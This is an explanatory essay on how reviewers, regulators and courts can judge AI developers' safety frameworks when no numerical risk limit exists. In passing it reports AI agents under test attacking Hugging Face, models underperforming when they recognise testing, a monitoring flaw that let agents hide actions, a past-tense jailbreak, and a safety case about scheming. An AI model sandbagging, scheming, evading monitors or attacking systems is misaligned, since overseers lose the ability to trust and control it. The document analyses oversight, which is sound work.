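# Reviewing AI safety frameworks when no number says how safe is safe enough

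## What is being reviewed, and why is there no agreed number?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, and when it will hold a model back or add safeguards. The first framework from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took effect in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers made voluntary promises to publish such documents. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to these documents, but no legislature or standards body has set a maximum level of risk.

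AI safety frameworks are hard to judge without an agreed limit on risk. A nuclear inspector can compare an estimate with a limit, but a court or regulator that doubts an AI developer's framework has to ask whether the developer's reasons hold up. Judges in other fields have long had to decide whether unsound reasons are enough to call a plan inadequate, but they are only starting to do so in AI.

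### From danger to release decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same order. The developer picks the dangers it will track, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each danger, it writes a threat model, which describes a plausible path from the AI model's abilities to large-scale harm. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Staff then run evaluations to test whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, the developer must protect the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and restrict what users can do with it, for instance by filtering dangerous requests or checking who the users are. Finally, the developer decides whether to release, delay or stop.

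The twelve documents differ more than this outline suggests. By METR's count, all twelve include safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The lack of this commitment in the other five matters more than it may seem, because a test that underrates the model makes every later step unreliable.

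OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review at each stage from research to release, and cited GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

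The documents also keep changing. Anthropic's version log (2026) lists four versions of its policy between late February and late May, and a fifth, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. So a reviewer first has to establish which text was in force on the day of the decision, and sometimes which document applies. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices correspond to the new legal duties. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

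### What a numerical standard looks like

At some point in this sequence, the developer needs a risk acceptance criterion, which is the test, in numbers or words, for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other industries often use a number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

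Engineers check a reactor against such a figure by calculating how often each chain of failures would occur. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the first backup pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and the second fails equally often, for unrelated reasons. The frequency of that chain is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million a year. The engineers do the same for every other chain they can identify, add up the results and compare the total with one in 10,000 a year.

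AI frameworks do contain numbers, but these measure a model's ability or the size of a harm rather than how much risk is acceptable. xAI and Magic tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets one threshold at a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that definition only partial credit, because a proper risk tolerance would state the most risk the company will accept, ideally as a probability together with a severity. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to American lawmakers also puts a number on harm but describes likelihood only in words. According to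 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the government could block a model only if the danger is both foreseeable and imminent and the threatened harm exceeds $1 billion in losses or 50 people dead or badly hurt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion. Written with guidance from more than 100 experts, it finds that, unlike in aviation and nuclear power, AI safety frameworks "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds". An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that the threshold is often implicit in how the company responds, for instance by restricting access or delaying a release, and is not based on measured evidence of harm.

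### Why nobody has filled the gap

One reason there is no agreed number is the lack of a track record. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an accident show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone would therefore take about 30,000 accident-free years. Nuclear engineers don't have that record either, but they can build an estimate from decades of failure data on pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no comparable parts to build an estimate from. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Developers also keep releasing new models, and an old model's record is weaker evidence about a new one.

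Misuse makes the risk harder to calculate. The reactor calculation is valid only if the second pump fails independently of the first, but an attacker who has got past one filter will try the same trick on the next and can teach it to others. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers defeated safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Anthropic expects its safeguards against weapons misuse to hold, but says in its policy that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The model itself can also make the risk harder to estimate, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and, in some experiments, have performed below their real ability.

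Companies also disagree about what to calculate. Most frameworks are based on how much a model adds to existing danger, which requires a baseline, and the baselines differ. For novices making known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives a world with the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. An estimate made under one company's definition would mean little under another's. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds. They could use expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, but for automated AI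 research they used the observed pace of AI progress, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence throughout.

Better science would not settle who gets to choose the threshold. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and asked why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. She treats this as partly a question of who has the authority to decide, and warns that a company could argue for a higher bar to escape stricter rules. The governments and companies at the Seoul summit hoped for shared thresholds, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative set. Developers now ask for outside help. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns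 of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with "agreed-upon baselines" for safeguards.

This last obstacle probably matters most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to adopt safety goals in 1986, when estimates of reactor risk were very uncertain, because Congress had put it in charge of reactors. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has no established mechanism even to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

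### Three ways to review one promise

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to not deploying models that reach the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A reviewer can do three different things with that sentence.

Compliance review checks whether the developer did what its own framework says. For OpenAI, this means checking whether the model reached High, whether safeguards were in place, and whether the right people approved them before release. Anthropic did a similar review of itself in 2024 and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Compliance review is good at catching such lapses, but it can check little about OpenAI's sentence, because OpenAI also decides what "sufficiently" means. If the company reached that judgement honestly and in the right order,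 it complied. Anthropic's current policy gives reviewers even less to check in places. Its demand that developers make a "strong argument" for safety appears among recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Reasons review checks whether the evidence and argument support the developer's conclusion that its safeguards suffice. Here the reviewer would ask for the tests behind the word "sufficiently". They would also ask whether the testers attacked the version that customers received, whether they had the time and skill of a plausible attacker, and what the company did with results suggesting that the safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's 2024 exercise also found a fault of this kind, as some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company thought the risk that it had badly underrated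 its models was low, and a reasons reviewer would ask what supported that judgment.

A reviewer can ask those questions without deciding how much risk is too much, even about claims that contain no figures. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect (misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Four narrower claims support that rating, two of them rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they do not all share the same weakness, which a reviewer can test. Engineers call a structured argument like this, backed by evidence, a safety case.

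In an outcome review, the reviewer decides whether the remaining risk is too high. The reviewer could accept every step of OpenAI's reasoning and still forbid the release, or could find the reasoning careless but the model safe enough. Without a numerical standard, the reviewer has to set the limit and explain where it came from.

In practice, judging the reasons is not sharply separate from deciding the outcome. A reviewer who keeps asking for one more test can block a model indefinitely without saying that the risk is too high.

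### Who reviews, and how closely

Much also depends on the reviewer. A regulator judging a developer usually has the best access to the evidence. It can employ specialists and demand documents, and its statute determines which of the three reviews it may carry out.

A court that judges the regulator is a step further back. The developer challenges a decision as too harsh, or a campaign group challenges it as too lenient, and the judge asks whether the regulator stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. If it did not, the court will usually quash and remit, that is, cancel the decision and send it back for the regulator to make again without the fault. (American courts say vacate and remand.)

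When an injured person or a public prosecutor sues the developer directly, however, there is no intervening decision by a regulator. The judge or jury must decide what the company did and whether it fell short of a legal duty such as reasonable care.

Auditors have only the powers that a contract or a statute gives them. Their instructions determine what they examine, which may be only compliance, and their findings are not binding unless a law or agreement attaches a consequence to them. The choice of auditor also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's governance, has had the power to approve the external reviewers of the company's risk reports. According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no standardised external audits of compliance with frameworks as of February 2026.

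In law, the standard of review is how closely a court examines someone else's decision when deciding whether to set it aside. A judge applying a strict standard decides the matter afresh, while one applying a lenient standard asks only whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the same result. For example, if a regulator accepts two weeks of adversarial testing as enough, a judge who would have preferred four must let that decision stand under the lenient standard. But if the regulator overlooked that the testers had worked on a different model from the one on sale, a court would probably set the decision aside under either standard.

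Deference is a court's readiness to accept the judgement of a decision-maker that knows the subject better. The usual argument for deferring to a regulator is that it has the experts and that the legislature chose it for the job. A developer also has experts, possibly better ones, but it profits from the release and no legislature chose it. Its claim to deference is weaker, although a judge with no technical staff may defer anyway. Deference is more dangerous when one reviewer relies on another. A regulator might accept the developer's word because the developer knows the model best, and a court might then accept the regulator's word because the regulator knows the field best. The framework would have passed two reviews without anyone outside the company testing the developer's reasons.

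## How can a justification fail if nobody has said how safe is safe enough?

Suppose a builder argues that a bridge will carry a ten-tonne lorry because a five-tonne lorry crossed it yesterday. The reason doesn't support the claim, even though the bridge may be strong enough for twenty tonnes. You can see this without knowing how strong the bridge ought to be.

Reasons review of an AI safety framework works the same way. The reviewer holds the developer to its own claim, so a stronger claim needs stronger evidence.

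### Finding the step that fails

This is easier when the developer has written a safety case, which sets out the argument in steps. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim to be shown, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk. The evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument explains why those results bear on the claim. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and what monitoring is in place. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must show that it followed its framework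 and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model below a given capability threshold is safe to release.

The argument is the easiest part for developers to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Without an argument connecting the two, a reviewer can't tell whether the tests would have revealed a novel attack or only familiar ones. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case just confirms a decision the company has already made. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing only one step among many. Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases instead try to justify a finished model.

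Google DeepMind's public safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how a reviewer can find a fault. It addresses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to show that one of them is unsupported.

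*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenged both DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm and its claim that Gemini lacks such stealth. The review took six people about four person-months. DeepMind had based the first claim on a comparison with human employees, whom ordinary oversight supposedly prevents from causing severe harm. It labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They also found a counter-example. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and nobody had needed to hide anything. On the second claim, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support for the conclusion that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own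 stealth tasks, but only weak support for the more important conclusion that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Safety engineers call a specific doubt about a safety case a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of a later safety case by the part of the case each one calls into question. One is that two claims rely on the same testing method, so they cannot count as independent support. An unresolved defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, but does not mean the case will fail.

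Reviewers may soon have more of these documents to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced them.

### Six defects

A reasons reviewer can look for six defects, and American courts apply a similar list to regulators under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision.

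The most basic way a justification can fail is by leaving out a relevant danger. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, because it could not fully automate the work of AI researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the danger doesn't require full automation. If AI systems ran and analysed every experiment while humans chose only the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's argument did not examine this route to the same harm.

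OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The risk process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models released to the public, but internal ones only "in some cases". A reviewer could ask why a model under test might fall outside that process.

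A developer may also leave contrary evidence unanswered. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who estimated whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or thought less of the model on reflection. METR saw weaknesses in this answer. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and employees may feel pressure to be reassuring in conversation, although METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

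Developers don't have to accept every criticism. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with two reviews of its 2025 work but did not endorse every concern, and chose to publish before settling the disagreements. A reviewer assessing the team's reasons would want to know whether any of those disagreements could have changed the conclusion.

Sometimes the developer presents its evidence honestly, but the data do not support the conclusion. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Every employee could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. For this reason, METR rates the clarity of the evidence separately from the quality of the reasoning. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) found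 the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places.

A milder version of the same problem arises when a justification relies on evidence that nobody outside the company has checked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI may well be right, but until someone checks, any safety argument that depends on the fixes relies on OpenAI's word.

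It is often easier to show that a justification contradicts the developer's own statements. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In that policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that none of the threat models it had not evaluated carried substantial risk. It also recognised potential risks from highly persuasive AI, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. It is hard to see how both positions could be right, because if Anthropic didn't understand the risk, it had no good basis for treating it as small.

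The same policy also weakened an earlier commitment without explaining why. Anthropic had promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues found that the 2025 version kept the commitment to pause but dropped the commitment to plan for it. Companies need to be able to change their policies, and some promises turn out to be useless. But the old promise is evidence that the company once thought the measure was necessary, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what changed. A good answer would be that a new safeguard does the same job.

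Finally, a justification can fail because the developer rejected a safer, feasible option without giving reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Reviewers can cite that figure when they ask a developer that still monitors only its riskiest runs why it doesn't monitor more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors, so the increase in its total computing may be much smaller than 20%. If the share were a tenth, the increase would be 2%. Another developer might have a good reason to refuse, for instance that its models are too weak to do similar damage, but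 it has to give that reason.

### Sixty failed attacks

Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The developer claims that fewer than 1% of attacks get past the filter, citing 60 independent attempts by hired testers, none of which succeeded.

Sixty failed attacks in a row do not show that a filter meets the developer's limit of 1%. If *p* is the true share of attacks that succeed, the chance that all 60 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^60. For a filter that 1% of attacks can beat, that chance is 0.99^60, or about 55%. For a filter that 3% can beat, three times the developer's limit, it is still about 16%.

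Statisticians usually ask for the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. This is the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The 60 attempts therefore show only that fewer than about 4.9% of attacks succeed. To support the claim of under 1%, the developer needs 299 attempts without a success, which is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05.

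The argument fails whatever level of risk is tolerable. Whether society could accept 10% of attacks succeeding or only one in a million, the developer has not shown that fewer than 1% do. The developer could repair the argument by testing more, or by claiming only "fewer than 5%", which the 60 attempts do support. If it made the weaker claim, someone would have to decide whether 5% is good enough, and reasons review can't settle that.

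The calculation so far assumes that the attempts were independent. Suppose six testers each tried ten rewordings of a different trick. If all ten rewordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the developer has six results rather than 60, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. If the rewordings are only partly related, the limit lies between 39% and the figure for 60 independent attempts.

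Unrepresentative attempts are worse, because adding more of them does not help. If the testers sent only single messages, but a tenth of real attacks unfolded over long conversations and half of those succeeded, real attackers would succeed at least 5% of the time. This would be true even if the filter stopped every single-message attack, and more single-message tests would not reveal it.

Something similar happened with a real model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match real use in both the mix of tasks and their length.

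### Too much risk on any standard

A reviewer can also accept the developer's estimate of the risk and show that a risk of that size is too high by every standard that anyone seriously defends. This is a form of outcome review, but the reviewer does not have to choose a limit.

Suppose people disagree about the highest acceptable yearly chance that a model causes an accident killing at least 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues use 1 in 10 million as an illustrative limit, others defend 1 in 100,000, and the most lenient participant defends 1 in 1,000. If the developer's own analysis gives 1 in 50, the justification fails under all three limits, and nobody needs to settle which is right. If the analysis gives 1 in 10,000, it meets only the most lenient limit, so the result depends on which limit is right.

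The standards also have to measure the same thing. Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public applies to the chance that a particular person dies. In a country of 70 million people, an accident that kills 1,000 of them once every 50 years gives the average person about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying from it each year. The developer in the example could claim to be well within the British limit, although that limit does little to restrict rare accidents that kill many people at once.

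It is also unclear who counts as "anyone". The argument would never work if a developer could defeat it just by naming a very lenient limit, so a limit should count only if its supporters give reasons for it and would accept it in similar cases. People who reject any fixed limit pose a harder problem. They may say the benefits justify a high risk, or that competitors would build the same model anyway. A reviewer has to answer those arguments before claiming that every standard leads to the same result.

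This approach is rarely usable at present because it needs an estimate of the risk. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks they reviewed had a process for producing probabilities. They suspect that an honest calculation would show an unacceptable risk even after counting the benefits, but they do not offer one. Companies also have a perverse incentive not to estimate their risk, because the estimate could show that it is unacceptable. A reasons reviewer can still ask how a company concluded, without an estimate, that the risk was acceptable.

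### Bad reasons do not prove danger

METR's assessment of Opus 4.6 shows that a reviewer can find a justification inadequate and still agree that the risk is low. In its original review, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. By then, METR had its own test results, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. METR (2025) had made a similar distinction in its review of Claude Opus 4. It thought Anthropic's evaluations could have missed some misaligned reasoning, which slightly lowered its confidence, but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

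A reviewer who finds that the reasons are bad can therefore demand better ones, but would need evidence of danger to show that the model is dangerous.

Strong evidence can also show that a risk is high. Suppose the developer in the earlier example ran thousands of varied tests and proved that exactly 1% of attacks succeed. An attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the filter might be useless against a patient attacker despite the excellent evidence for the 1% figure.

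A well-argued claim about added risk can also mislead. A developer might show convincingly that its model adds little danger because rival models already offer the same help, even though the total danger is high. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post, praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for covering both the absolute risk and the risk that the company adds. Both risk statements pass a reasons review if the reasoning is sound, but the review doesn't settle whether the total risk is tolerable.

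### Does the reviewer have a hidden limit?

The most serious objection to reasons review is that nobody can say how much evidence is enough without some view of how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. A reviewer might demand 95% confidence in a filter against weapons advice but accept 80% for a filter against swearing. This would be sensible only because a mistake about weapons advice does more harm. The reviewer would be applying a view about tolerable risk without stating it.

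Barrett and colleagues' review gives the objection some support. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also had to judge for themselves how rigorous the case should be. One of their counter-examples, CrowdStrike's faulty update, meets their definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Another, the trading firm Knight Capital, does not, because it lost a little more than $460 million after a software error in 2012. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and perhaps neither example meets that definition. The strength of the reviewers' criticism therefore depends partly on how bad a harm must be to count as severe, and nobody has agreed on that.

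The objection is much weaker against the finding about the 60 attacks. The 95% confidence level is only a convention, but the finding also holds at lower levels. The developer would need 230 attempts without a success for 90% confidence, 161 for 80%, and 69 even for 50%. Sixty attempts support the claim with only about 45% confidence, so whatever the reviewer's private views, the argument fails on any standard of proof that requires the evidence to make the claim more likely than not.

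With 200 unsuccessful attacks instead, the confidence would be about 87%, so a reviewer who wanted 80% would accept the claim and one who wanted 95% would reject it. The developer's claim gives no basis for choosing between them. The objection succeeds in this case because the result depends on the reviewer's tolerance for risk.

METR's criticism of the staff survey is closer to the case of the 60 attacks. The survey's lowest answer covered everything up to 50%, and nobody would describe a 49% chance as very low. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", but its criticism did not depend on 1% being the limit. If the lowest answer had been "under 5%", METR would have had to defend its own view of what "very low" means.

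The objection does not defeat reasons review, but it limits what a reviewer can claim to find without taking a position on risk. A reviewer can identify large gaps between claim and evidence, contradictions, and unexplained changes of policy on any reasonable standard. Close cases depend on the reviewer's own standard. A reviewer can be honest about this by giving the most lenient standard on which the finding still holds, as with the 45% figure above. An agreed number would remove some of this discretion, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether the tests were representative.

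A reviewer can also set the acceptable risk at zero by insisting that the developer resolve every doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes the doubt that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and more evidence cannot settle it. A reviewer who refused to pass any case with such a doubt would block every release. Barrett and colleagues suggest a better rule, that a doubt may remain if someone has assessed, disclosed and accepted the risk it leaves. They criticised DeepMind for acknowledging several doubts about its own argument without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

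## What do American courts require when a statute sets no number?

American judges have for decades reviewed decisions made under statutes that set no number, mostly in disputes about cars, chemicals and nuclear waste. Congress often tells an agency to make something "safe", or to protect health with a margin to spare, and leaves the agency to work out what that means. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by the agency's decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the court examines the agency's reasons and applies a fairly lenient standard.

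### The airbags nobody mentioned

The leading case concerns a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in every new American car. The statute calls for standards that are practicable and meet the need for safety, but sets no tolerable number of road deaths. When the Transportation Department issued the rule in 1977, it expected carmakers to fit airbags in 60% of cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to use belts in about 99%, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, decided it could no longer predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It thought the rule was no longer worth its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it. The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued.

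In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court may not replace the agency's judgement with its own, or uphold the agency's decision for a reason the agency never gave.

If detachable belts don't work, the obvious response is to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency's worst mistake was that its statement did not contain one sentence on that option. In court, lawyers defending the decision argued that airbags were hard to fit in small cars and might provoke public hostility, but White refused to consider these arguments because they were not NHTSA's reasons. NHTSA had also dismissed belts that cannot be detached by treating them like the ignition interlock, an unpopular device that stopped a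 car from starting until the driver buckled up. A non-detachable belt doesn't stop a car from starting, and the agency never explained why the public would hate it just as much.

The third fault was in how NHTSA handled the evidence. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA replied that these drivers were unusual and that their cars also had interlocks. White accepted this, because the agency's experts should judge how far a survey applies. But NHTSA had overlooked that a manual belt has to be fastened on every trip, while an automatic one keeps working until somebody detaches it. The agency's own studies had found that inertia helped explain low belt use, and 20% to 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes. White allowed that an agency may act despite serious uncertainty, but it can't just recite the words "substantial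 uncertainty". It has to explain what the evidence shows and, usually, why it didn't look for more before acting.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it dropped airbags and non-detachable belts. Only five rejected its explanation for dropping detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought that explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. Judges are more likely to split over whether a thin reason is enough than over whether a reason is missing.

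The Court sent the matter back without ordering airbags, and NHTSA could rescind the rule again if it gave a rational explanation. The Transportation Secretary instead adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a later court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Three statutes without a figure

A missing number causes more trouble when nobody knows how much harm there is to prevent, as with AI. In the *State Farm* case, by contrast, nobody doubted that seatbelts save lives.

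Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10, but its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to reduce exposure as far as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the change would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for only about 35,000 workers.

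In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens objected that a safe workplace is not the same as a risk-free one. Before OSHA could tighten its benzene limit of 10 parts per million, it had to find that long-term exposure at that level more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. OSHA had never asked whether it did, and even in its call for public comments it asked only whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit.

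Stevens called this requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could err on the side of caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

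Those examples are a factor of a million apart, and the only estimate in dispute fell between them. An industry witness had testified that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is one death a year per 90,000 workers, or about a 1 in 2,000 chance of death over a 45-year career. Stevens did not say whether such a risk was significant. OSHA could have argued that it was, or that the true figure was higher, but it had treated the question as irrelevant because it believed it had to choose the most protective feasible limit either way.

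The opinion later became influential, but only two other justices joined the passage containing the examples, and four dissented. Chief Justice Burger, one of the two, wrote that OSHA had to quantify the risk well enough to call it significant in an understandable way, and added, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say." In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time after estimating the risk.

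In the same year, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, considered a complaint that a regulator had done too little. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, seemed to carry some cancer risk at any dose. The EPA's 1976 standards required plants to cut emissions by about 95%, the most that the best available technology could achieve. The agency had estimated that uncontrolled plants would cause up to 20 cancers per year of exposure among the 4.6 million people living nearby, so the standards would leave about one at most. The EPA never said whether that was acceptable. In 1977 it proposed tighter limits to settle a lawsuit, but it took no final action for more than seven years and withdrew the proposal in 1985,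 partly because of the cost.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that if no level is known to be safe, the limit must be zero. The EPA replied that the best available technology was enough. Judge Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected both positions. The EPA first had to decide, on health grounds alone, what level of emissions carries an "acceptable" risk. It could consider cost and technology only afterwards, when setting the extra margin. The order matters because a limit based on cost might be a sensible bargain without anyone having found it safe. At the hearing, for example, the EPA's lawyer said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99 when going lower would cost far too much.

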